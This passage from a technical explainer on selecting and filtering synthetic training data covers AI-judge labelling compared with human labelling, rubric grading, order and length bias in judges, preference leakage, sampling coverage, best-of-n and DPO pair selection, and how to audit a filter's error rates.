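Every transcript in the dataset showed the right action, so the weak result did not come from the judge missing bad transcripts. The judge's criterion covered the assistant's actions but not its reasons for them. The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions, applied the same filter, and removed the instructions before training. These answers more often explained the ethical reasons for refusing, and the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

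In Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. Claude wrote and revised each user's message, answered it, and then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Training on this data reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the final rewrite. A filter can only choose among the answers the generator has written, so rewriting helps when good answers are missing or rare. The researchers report these results mainly for one model and on Anthropic's own tests, and they expect newer models to need fewer separate steps.

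### How RLAIF compared with RLHF in 2023

Bai and colleagues used AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, so they did not test whether AI labels could replace human ones entirely. Lee and colleagues tested this at Google with PaLM 2, now an old family of models. They used the largest version as the labeller and trained the smallest. RLAIF and RLHF used the same prompts and response pairs, and human evaluators compared the results.

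The table gives the share of comparisons won by the model named first. The corrected figures estimate what that share would have been if both answers had been the same length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, corrected | Helpful dialogue | Dialogue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against the starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
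| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant. On harmful prompts, evaluators rated 88% of answers harmless after RLAIF, 76% after RLHF and 64% from the starting model.

The labeller agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compare this with agreement of 73% to 77% between people, but they tested the labeller only on pairs where people had expressed high confidence, which made its task easier. Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue). The final models still did equally well, so a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is an incomplete guide to its usefulness.

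Lee and colleagues also skipped the reward model and used the judge's scores as the reward. With the smallest PaLM 2 as judge, the resulting summaries beat the starting model's 74% of the time, compared with 68% when they trained a reward model on the same judge's judgements. One likely reason is that a reward model becomes less reliable as the answers it scores change during training. For helpful dialogue, the same model was both the judge and the starting model, and training still produced a 66% win rate. A model can therefore improve using its own judgements, at least on this kind of task.

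These experiments covered only summaries and conversation. With prompts from a fourth source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, neither method helped much after correction for length. The experiments support using AI labels for general helpfulness and harm more than for specialised facts or long reasoning.

### Grading against a rubric

A single overall verdict mixes correctness with completeness, tone and anything else that influences the judge. A rubric lists criteria to assess separately. An example rubric in Lambert's chapter, for a request to suggest five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibit, has "hard rules", such as naming exactly five, and "principles", such as writing clearly. The judge checks the response against each item, and the developer combines the results.

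Suppose the question is why salt melts ice on roads. A rubric might give 5 points for saying that salt lowers the freezing point of water, 3 for adding that this stops working in extreme cold, and 1 for an example. It might also subtract 2 points for claiming that salt heats the ice. An answer that explains the freezing point and gives an example but also makes that false claim scores 4 out of 9, or 0.44. An answer that meets only the first two criteria scores 8 out of 9, or 0.89, even if it is less pleasant to read.

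*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats checking against an answer key as the simplest rubric, with one criterion of weight 1. The answer earns 1 if it matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Rubrics with more criteria can also grade answers to questions that have no single correct answer, and can penalise bad reasoning behind a correct result. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes one experiment that used answer checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones, and found that the mixture worked better than either alone. Lambert reports meaningful gains from training with rubrics in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy.

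Writing a rubric for every prompt is itself expensive, so models usually do it. One instruction in Lambert's chapter asks for 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer, each clear enough for a non-expert to apply. Where possible, developers start from one general rubric per subject. However, a rubric can leave out criteria that matter, and if the reference answer is wrong, the judge will consistently reward responses that repeat the mistake.

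### Order and length

Judge models can be swayed by which answer comes first. To measure this, Lee and colleagues showed models each pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time. The largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, the next largest for 21% and the smallest for 56%. In those cases, the largest model nearly always chose the answer shown first, while the smaller two nearly always chose the one shown second.

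To correct for this, they averaged the two results. If the judge in the tax example gives an answer a 77% preference when it comes first and 45% when it comes second, the averaged label is 61%. This keeps either answer from benefiting from its position, but it doubles the number of judgements. It also doesn't help a weak judge understand the answers. Even with averaging, the smallest model agreed with human choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs.

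Length is harder to deal with because a longer answer may be better. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before training, 164 after RLAIF and 161 after RLHF. Correcting for length reduced RLAIF's win rate against the starting model from 71% to 59%. These figures don't isolate a judge model's own preference for length, because training on human labels lengthened the summaries almost as much and human evaluators chose the winners.

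To correct for length, the researchers fitted a curve that predicted the evaluators' choices from the ratio of the two answers' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length. This makes the comparison fairer but does not shorten the answers. Lee and colleagues suggest that training all the models to write answers of similar length would be sounder. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses a judge model, also corrects for length, and *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that length affects the benchmark's results much less than it did in the first version.

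### Preference for related models

Lambert cites research showing that models prefer their own answers. Li and colleagues found that a judge model also prefers answers from other models trained on its text, an effect they call preference leakage. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. Then the original three models judged the copies against each other.

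Their score compares how often a copy wins under the model that taught it with its average win rate under both judges. If w_own is the win rate from its own teacher and w_other the win rate from the rival copy's teacher, the score for that copy is

$$\frac{w_{\text{own}} - \bar{w}}{\bar{w}}, \qquad \bar{w} = \frac{w_{\text{own}} + w_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

and the researchers average this over the two copies. If each copy wins 60% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 40% with the other's, the score is 20%.

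Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training text. The table gives the results for copies trained on GPT-4o and Gemini text.

| Relation of the judge to the writer of the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

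The effect depends heavily on the models compared. The score was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and all the large scores in the main experiment came from comparisons that included Gemini. Leakage also depended on the training method, falling to 5.2% when the related models only labelled pairs of answers and the copies learned from those labels. A model seems to pass on more of its preferences through the text it writes than through the labels it gives.

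The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own copies' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which copy had written an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Style and layout seem to explain part of the preference. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, leakage between the GPT-4o and Gemini copies fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed. Such a preference makes a filter more likely to pass bad answers from related models.

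To compare remedies, Li and colleagues took pairs that people had already judged and measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured a related model than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points without any remedy. It was 18.3 when the prompt warned the judge about the bias and 18.7 when the answers were paraphrased, so neither helped. Step-by-step reasoning lowered it slightly, to 15.6, and adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples lowered it to 7.3. It is surprising that paraphrasing failed when removing style had worked, which suggests that developers need to test a remedy with the judge and data they will actually use. Developers who have a choice can avoid much of the problem by using an unrelated judge, though model makers often don't disclose whose text they trained on.

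### Facts the judge doesn't know

Asking again helps little when the judge lacks the relevant facts. Suppose it has them for 80% of pairs and gets 95% of those right, but guesses on the rest. Its overall accuracy will be 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. Swapping the order of the answers removes any order bias from the guesses, but they will still be right only half the time. If the judge has learned something false, it will consistently choose the wrong answer instead of guessing.

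Researchers disagree on how much repeated sampling helps, even in ordinary cases. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement by averaging over five written explanations, while Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered agreement with people. Lee and colleagues' agreement figures also can't be used to detect false beliefs that the judge shares with the human labellers.

A better remedy is to give the judge the missing information, through a reference answer, a search engine or a rubric that includes the facts. Someone must then supply and check those facts. Search engines and other tools also helped Liu and colleagues' human labellers. Developers have also trained specialised judges, but according to Lambert, few published training recipes use them. He thinks the leading general models are usually good enough unless the task depends on private information.

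### Replacing people, or some of them

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise means errors that vary from one label to the next, and collecting more labels can cancel them out. If five people each independently choose the better answer 75% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. But if a judge model is right on 85% of pairs and always gives the same judgement on a given pair, asking it five times leaves its accuracy at 85%. Its mistakes may also share a cause, such as a bias toward a certain layout, which the trained model can learn as if it were part of the task.

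The rule overestimates people in some cases. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for instance, shared a tendency to miss falsehoods stated confidently, which a majority vote would not fix. The rule also overestimates weak judge models, some of which change their verdict on most pairs when the two items are swapped. The relevant comparison is between the people and the model available, on the particular fault the filter needs to catch.

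AI labels are cheaper and faster to collect than human labels, which favours them for routine work. Bai and colleagues add that anyone can read the short constitution that guides AI labels, while it is hard to summarise what a model has learned from tens of thousands of human labels. They also warn that automating supervision may make decisions harder to see. Lee and colleagues caution that the trained model can pick up a judge's biases and amplify them. They recommend treating careful labels from trained experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and law. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human labels later.

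Pooling human and AI labels may not improve on human labels alone. Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on both kinds of label for summaries, and the model trained with it beat the starting model 71% of the time. With human labels alone, the figure was 74%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Bai and colleagues instead had people judge helpfulness and a model judge harm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes theoretical work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones and provides guarantees for recovering human preferences.

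Developers commonly send hard or high-stakes items to people and leave the rest to models, according to Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a publisher's summary of Lambert's chapter. If a model labels 100,000 pairs at one cent each, and people relabel the 10,000 with the lowest model confidence at $1 each, the total cost is $11,000, compared with $100,000 for having people label every pair.

The savings depend on finding the pairs the model judged wrongly. If the model is wrong on 40% of the 10,000 uncertain pairs and 10% of the other 90,000, it makes 4,000 errors in the first group and 9,000 in the second. Even perfect human labels on the uncertain pairs would leave 9,000 of the 13,000 errors. Developers therefore also need people to check some of the model's confident verdicts.

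## Sampling candidates and choosing which to keep

A filter can keep only what the generator produces. Suppose each answer to a prompt is right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that n samples include at least one right answer, known as coverage, is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If q is 10%, a set of 16 samples contains at least one right answer 81% of the time. If q is 1%, it does so only 15% of the time, and reaching 81% would take 168 samples.

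A generator's average success rate doesn't determine its coverage, because success rates vary across prompts. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time on half of the prompts and never right on the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, but 16 samples per prompt will cover only 49% of the prompts, and more samples can't raise coverage above 50%.

### Why easy prompts take over

When every prompt gets the same number of samples, easy prompts supply most of the kept data. If the generator gets 100 easy prompts right half the time and 100 hard prompts right 1% of the time, 16 samples per prompt yield about 800 right answers to the easy prompts and 16 to the hard ones. The hard prompts supply about 2% of the kept data, and about 85 of them supply none.

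In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in MetaMathQA, a widely used set of model-written maths solutions. Part of MetaMathQA answers problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems that people sorted into five levels of difficulty. The hardest level has the most problems in MATH, but 51.1% of them had no correct model-written solution, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions in the dataset.

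The simplest remedy is to cap how many answers each prompt can contribute. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) describes sampling 32 solutions per maths problem and 64 per programming problem from Google's PaLM 2 models, and keeping at most 10 correct ones for each problem. But a cap removes easy answers without adding hard ones. In the example above, a cap of four per prompt leaves about 399 easy answers and the same 16 hard ones, so the hard share rises from 2% to 4%.

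Developers can collect more answers to hard prompts by sampling those prompts more often. Tong and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, using a 7-billion-parameter maths model to generate solutions. In one, they sampled each problem until it had 40 correct solutions. In the other, they set each problem's target number of correct solutions in proportion to its difficulty, measured by the share of wrong answers, with a target of 192 for the hardest. Both methods stopped after a maximum number of attempts per problem. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks after training on datasets of about 590,000 examples.

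| Model trained | Equal attempts | Equal correct solutions | More for harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained three to five points, and the two stronger ones gained about one. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, in which case new problems would help more than new solutions. On GSM8K, a set of easy school problems, favouring hard problems slightly lowered accuracy for all four models.

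One correct solution per hard problem is apparently not enough. When Tong and colleagues added a single solution for each problem that equal sampling had missed, accuracy on MATH barely improved. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a similar test on 90 combinatorics and probability problems, with 1 to 10 correct solutions to each in the training data. For some problems, the model needed to train on several solutions to get even one of 16 attempts right.

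The extra sampling takes a lot of computing. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million samples, which took roughly 160 days on one A100 graphics processor. They estimate that about a tenth as many samples would have met the target for 90% of the problems instead of 95%.

A stronger generator is another way to cover hard prompts. Raising the success rate on a prompt from 1% to 5% lifts the coverage of 16 samples from 15% to 56%. The weaker generator would need 82 samples to reach 56%, about five times as many, so it is still cheaper if the stronger one costs ten times as much per sample.

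Hard prompts also raise the share of wrong answers among those a filter keeps. Suppose a filter keeps 90% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. On prompts where half the answers are right, about 2% of the kept answers are wrong. On prompts where 1% are right, 69% of the kept answers are wrong. In Feng and colleagues' theory, that is past the "breakdown point" where filtering can no longer keep training from failing. Sampling until 40 answers pass would then collect mostly wrong answers. Tong and colleagues checked only final answers, and they acknowledge that a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning.

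Some developers drop the hardest prompts instead. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains a model to research questions on the web, runs each question four times and discards those the model always or never gets right. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) also excludes tasks without a correct sample, but keeps a controlled share of those the model always gets right. Four attempts are a crude test of difficulty, because a model with a 10% chance of answering a question correctly fails all four 66% of the time. Discarding that question as impossible loses one that the model would usually get right at least once in 16 attempts.

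Open-ended prompts have no success rate by which to measure difficulty. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) instead uses the average reward-model score of several samples, and reports that the resulting ranking of prompts partly carries over between models. Reward-model scores for different prompts may not be comparable, so this measure should be used with care.

### Having a good answer and finding it

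Coverage sets an upper limit on what selection can achieve. In Feng and colleagues' eigenvalue experiment, the generator's own choices fell far short of that limit. They trained the generator on 200,000 matrices and produced candidates by beam search, which builds several answers at once, token by token, and keeps the most likely ones at each step. The table counts an answer as correct if it is within 1% of the true value.

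| Candidates | Problems with a correct candidate | Generator's top choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

As the number of candidates grew, the generator's top choice became slightly less accurate. At the stricter 0.5% tolerance, coverage rose from 2.4% to 22.9%, but the accuracy of the top choice didn't change. An outside judge could therefore add as many as 41 points at the 1% tolerance.

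The table also shows that the coverage formula can greatly overestimate coverage when its assumptions don't hold. Fifty independent samples, each with a 20.2% chance of being correct, would almost always include a correct one. Actual coverage was only 60.4%, presumably because some matrices are much harder than others and because beam search tends to produce nearly identical candidates.

When answers are short enough to compare, a majority vote among samples can improve accuracy without a judge. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter generator averaged 39.0% on hard problems when it took the most likely token at each step. Choosing the most common of its sampled answers gave 48.2%, and at least one sample was right on 81.9% of the problems. The vote fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, which left most of the gap between 39.0%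 and 81.9% for a better filter to close.

### Rules for choosing

*Rejection Sampling*, another chapter of Lambert's textbook, describes the method as widely used but poorly documented, with no standard implementation. Developers sample several candidates for each prompt, score them, and fine-tune on the selected ones. In his lecture on the method, Lambert gives typical settings of 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt and a temperature of 0.7 to 1.0. Temperature controls how often the generator picks less likely tokens, and if it were too low, the candidates would be nearly identical.

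Once every candidate has a score, developers can apply one of these rules:

- Threshold: fix a cut-off, and keep every candidate that scores at least that much.
- Best-of-n: for each prompt, keep the candidate with the highest score.
- Top K overall: pool the candidates for all prompts, sort them by score, and keep the first K.
- Best against worst: for each prompt, make a preference pair with the highest-scoring candidate as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer.
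- Gap threshold: for each prompt, compare every pair of candidates, and keep the pairs whose scores differ by more than a set amount.

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to four candidates, a to d, for each of three prompts:

| Prompt | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convert miles to kilometres | 9.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| Summarise a lease | 8.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Prove an inequality | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

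The rules then select the following:

| Rule | Conversion | Summary | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 8 | a, b, c | a | none |
| Best-of-4 | a | a | a |
| Top 3 overall | a, b, c | none | none |
| Best against worst | a over d | a over d | a over d |
| Gap above 2 | none | a over b, a over c, a over d, b over d, c over d | none |

A threshold suits scores with a fixed meaning, such as the share of tests that a program passes or the points it earns on a rubric. It can reject every candidate for a prompt, which helps when all of them are bad. A threshold works less well with a reward model trained on preference pairs, because such a model only learns to rank answers to the same prompt.

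Best-of-n needs only that ranking, and it keeps every prompt in the dataset. But it always keeps one response per prompt, so one of the four attempts at the proof in the example enters the training data even if all four are invalid.

Taking the top K overall fixes the size of the dataset and suits a developer who wants the best material regardless of topic. It also relies on scores being comparable across prompts. Lambert warns that it can favour easy prompts, and in the example it fills the whole dataset with unit conversions.

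Developers often combine best-of-n with a threshold. *GraphForge* (2026), which trains models to carry out office-style tasks, sampled up to four attempts at each of 2,000 tasks and kept the best attempt only if a judge model using a rubric scored it above 0.95. After further checks of validity and behaviour, 462 tasks remained, with one attempt each.

Selection is worthwhile only if it beats random choice from the same candidates, and Lambert recommends running that comparison. *GraphForge* includes one, using the same 462 tasks. Training on randomly chosen attempts gave the weakest results overall, and it lowered the model's rating on GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, by 9.0 and 9.5 points in two measurements. The main selection method raised the rating by 7.2 and 11.0 points. An alternative judging method raised it by 34.1 and 25.3 points but did worse than the main method overall,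 so *GraphForge* gives stronger evidence for selecting at all than for any particular way of judging.

### Choosing pairs for preference training

The two pair rules produce data for methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. DPO does not need a reward model during training, but a reward model can choose the pairs beforehand.

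Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) used the gap threshold in *RS-DPO*. They sampled 16 answers per prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs, and converted each pair's score difference into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula. They kept pairs whose probability was above a threshold, which they set at 0.80, 0.85 or 0.90. A probability of 0.85 corresponds to a score difference of 1.73.

They compared this with other ways of making pairs from the same prompts in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They used Llama 2 7B, now an old model, and GPT-4 compared its answers to 300 questions with those of a fixed older model.

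| Training data | Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 60.2% |
| Pairs and labels from the original dataset | 10,300 | 65.3% |
| Best against a random other answer | 10,300 | 70.0% |
| Best against worst | 10,300 | 72.5% |
| Gap threshold, 0.90 | 12,795 | 73.8% |
| Gap threshold, 0.85 | 32,640 | 74.2% |
| Gap threshold, 0.80 | 63,938 | 79.7% |

The standard errors are between 2.3 and 2.9 points, so with about the same number of pairs, the gap threshold is indistinguishable from pairing the best response with the worst. Its advantage was larger at a threshold of 0.80, but that setting also used six times as many pairs. A looser threshold did not always help. On prompts from another dataset, WebGPT, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 with the same reward model reduced the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%. Khaki and colleagues suggest that training is harder when the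 two responses in a pair are similar in quality.

A gap threshold can also take most of its pairs from a few prompts. In the invented example, all five pairs come from the lease summary, because its scores vary most. Developers who want even coverage would need to cap the number of pairs per prompt.

Taking the best and worst answers from a much larger sample does not improve the preference pairs. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 for four small models, and results on AlpacaEval 2 fluctuated or fell. From 200 answers per prompt, they then picked the best, the worst and those closest to five points on the score distribution, ranging from two standard deviations below the mean to two above. They trained each model on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven answers.

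The best results usually came from pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, this gave a length-corrected win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points higher than pairing the best answer with the worst. Pairing two good answers, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%. Best-worst pairs had the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting. A plausible explanation for their weaker results is that the worst of 200 answers is so obviously broken that the model learns little from rejecting it.

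They therefore recommend choosing the best of all n answers but rejecting the worst of only five. With this method, results improved as n increased, up to a point. The worst of five is only a rough substitute for an answer scoring two standard deviations below the mean, since the lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below it.

A large score gap between two answers is not enough if both are poor. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that the DPO objective does not directly increase the likelihood of very good answers that are missing from the pairs. In the invented example, a pair of failed proofs doesn't show the model a valid one. Developers can avoid this by requiring a minimum score for the chosen answer as well as a minimum gap.

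### What best-of-n gains

Best-of-n produces a different distribution of answers from the generator's own, and KL divergence measures how different. To calculate it, give each possible answer a rank u, the share of the generator's answers that score no higher. For a single sample, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has the density nuⁿ⁻¹, so high ranks become more likely and low ones less. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

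$$\log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The result is 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is an upper bound on the divergence. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half. Choosing the better one can at most double its probability, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every possible answer is so improbable that the same one is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. This is usually true of long essays, but not of answers to yes/no questions.

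Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n samples scores higher than a fresh sample from the generator at most n/(n + 1) of the time. When there are no ties, this follows because the fresh sample has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring highest among all n + 1 samples.

The expected gain depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a normal distribution, the highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If score and quality are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the expected gain in quality is ρ times the gain in score, with both measured in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average about 0.88 standard deviations better in quality than the average answer.

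| n | KL bound | Highest possible win rate | Gain in score | Gain in quality at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | 2.34 | 1.17 |

Each fourfold increase in sampling adds less quality than the one before. Going from 16 to 64 samples adds 0.29 standard deviations. A better judge could add the same amount with 16 samples by raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.66. Developers have to compare the cost of generating more text with the cost of better judging.

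The calculation should use the correlation between score and quality among answers to the same prompt. A reward model may seem accurate across a whole dataset because it gives high scores to answers to easy prompts, which tend to be good, but that doesn't help it choose among 16 answers to one prompt. The calculation also assumes that the correlation is equally strong at the top of the scale, but under strong selection, higher scores can stop corresponding to higher quality.

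### Combining program checks with learned scores

An automatic checker can run tests on code or compare a final answer with a known one, but it can't measure whether an explanation is clear. A reward model can score any answer, but its scores are sometimes wrong about correctness. Developers usually run the checker first and then use the reward model to rank the answers that pass. If 5 of 16 sampled programs pass their tests, developers use the reward model to choose among those 5, even if a program that failed has the highest score.

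Adding the test result to the reward model's score can rank a failing program above a passing one. If passing the tests is worth 1 point and the reward model gives between 0 and 2, a failing program with a reward of 1.8 scores higher than a passing program with a reward of 0.6, which totals 1.6. Removing failing programs before comparing rewards prevents this.

If the two filters make independent mistakes, their pass rates multiply. Suppose 60% of candidates are wrong, and a program check keeps 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Then 13.6% of the kept answers are wrong. Adding a reward model whose threshold keeps 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones lowers the combined pass rates to 76% and 3%, and the error rate to 5.6%. The gain will be smaller if wrong answers that pass the program check also tend to get high scores from the reward model. The combination works best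 when the reward model detects problems the program can't check for, such as faulty reasoning behind a correct answer.

Selection can keep several solutions instead of only the one with the highest learned score. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* starts with solutions that have correct answers and acceptable length, then compares keeping all of them, only the one a learned verifier scores highest, or a targeted mixture. Keeping all of them gave 60.1% on easy and medium problems, but a second run with a different random seed gave 55.7%. The mixture fell from 42.9% to 37.0% on hard problems. The paper also reports that results for the same trained model can vary by about 3 points depending on how the computer groups the questions during evaluation. Differences of a few points between selection rules therefore mean little without repeated runs.

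Other developers rank correct answers by how efficiently the model reached them. *SlimSearcher* scored successful attempts by the number of tokens and the cost of web searches and other tools, and kept the most economical attempt at each question.

A known answer can also be used to score the reasoning. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) does this for models that predict which item a user will choose next. A scoring model estimates the probability of the correct item from the user's history alone, then again with a candidate explanation added. If the probability is 2% from the history alone, an explanation that raises it to 5% is useful and one that lowers it to 1% is harmful. For each case, the developers keep the explanation that raises the probability most, or none if no explanation raises it.

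When no candidate passes, developers can show the generator the answer and ask for a solution that leads to it. *Beyond Human Data* reports that in preliminary experiments this substantially increased the number of solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning. A program that checks only the final answer can't catch these solutions, because the generator has copied the answer from the prompt.

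Passing a check also doesn't guarantee that an example is worth training on. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a test on another recommendation task, in which the developers sampled eight responses per prompt and kept the first that finished its reasoning, returned a valid list and put the correct item at the top. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on these responses, but no trained version beat the starting model on development data.

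### Removing duplicates and keeping variety

The rules so far apply to each candidate or pair separately, so they can fill a dataset with copies. Developers can remove exact duplicates by comparing the text after standardising spaces and punctuation. Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity, such as one based on the embeddings that researchers used to measure variety across models. If several candidates are too similar, the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

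*CoScale-RL* uses a simpler measure to check whether a trained model is repeating its training data. It compares the beginning of a new solution with every training solution and records the longest match as a share of the new solution's tokens. If the first 10% of a solution's tokens match one training solution and the first 15% match another, its duplicate rate is 15%. This measure detects copied openings but misses reworded arguments.

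A quota limits how many examples of one kind enter the dataset. Suppose a maths problem has 30 correct solutions, of which 24 use algebra, 4 use a diagram and 2 use a symmetry argument. A random choice of 10 would keep 8 algebraic solutions on average, and would omit both symmetry solutions 44% of the time. A limit of 4 per method also keeps 10 solutions, but includes 4 that use algebra, all 4 that use a diagram and both that use symmetry. Developers can set similar quotas for topics, languages or levels of difficulty.

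When there are no obvious categories, developers can choose examples that are far apart. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) describes one such method, farthest-point sampling, which it uses as a baseline:

1. Represent each example as a point, for instance by its embedding.
2. Choose one example at random.
3. For every remaining example, find the distance to the nearest one already chosen.
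4. Add the example for which this distance is largest.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the dataset is full.

If five solutions lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 9 and 10 and the first choice is 0, the method adds 10 and then 2. It chooses 2 over 9 because 9 is closer to 10 than 2 is to 0. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* finds that a model generalises better after reinforcement learning if it was first trained on varied reasoning.

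Developers need to check correctness before using farthest-point sampling, because it favours unusual examples, including garbled answers. They also need to remove duplicates before applying a cap, or ten versions of one solution can take all ten places.

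## Measuring the filter's errors before training on its choices

A filter's pass rates depend on the generator and the task, so developers need to measure them on the candidates they plan to train on. A basic audit has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of candidates before filtering, with enough from each topic and level of difficulty.
2. Label each one right or wrong by a method more reliable than the filter, such as experts with search tools who don't know the filter's verdicts.
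3. Run the filter on the sample to estimate φ, the share of right candidates it keeps, and ψ, the share of wrong ones.
4. Calculate both rates separately for each topic and level of difficulty.
5. After filtering the full dataset, check a random sample of the kept items and another of the discarded ones.

Developers who use the labelled sample to set the filter's cut-off need a fresh sample for the audit. Otherwise they will overestimate how well the filter works.

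The estimate of ψ depends only on the wrong candidates, so it can be imprecise even when the sample is large. If 300 of 1,000 candidates are wrong and the filter keeps 60 of them, the estimate is 0.2, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.045. If those 300 are spread evenly over ten topics, a topic with an estimated ψ of 0.2 has a margin of about 0.14, so its true ψ could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34.

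Checking only the kept items gives the error rate of the training data, but not φ, the share of right answers the filter keeps, or ψ, the share of wrong answers it keeps. Suppose a filter keeps 69,000 of 100,000 candidates, and reviewers check 300 kept items and 300 discarded ones. They find 26 wrong answers among the kept items and 232 among the discarded ones. At these rates, the filter kept about 6,000 wrong answers and discarded about 24,000, so ψ is about 6,000/30,000, or 0.2. The same calculation for right answers gives a φ of about 63,000/70,000, or 0.9. Reading the discarded items also shows which good answers the filter loses, such as those that use an unusual method.

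A dataset can contain many errors even if a random sample from it has none. If 1% of the kept items are wrong, a random sample of 300 will contain no errors 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, of the time. Finding no errors in 300 items therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1%, which could still mean nearly 10,000 wrong answers in a dataset of a million. For an error-free sample of n items, this upper limit is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes a sample of about 3,000. Developers should also sample by topic, because a random sample can easily miss errors confined to a small topic. A topic that makes up 0.5% of the data is absent from 22% of random samples of 300.

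These limits assume that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half and find none in a sample of 300, the true error rate could still be as high as about 2%. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers caught at most 9% of confidently stated falsehoods. At that rate, the limit is about 11%.

### The same filter with different supplies

The error rate after filtering also depends on how many candidates were wrong beforehand. The table shows the results of applying the filter from the earlier example, with φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.2, to four sets of 1,000 candidates.

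| Wrong before filtering | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Wrong after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 630 | 60 | 8.7% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 160 | 47% |
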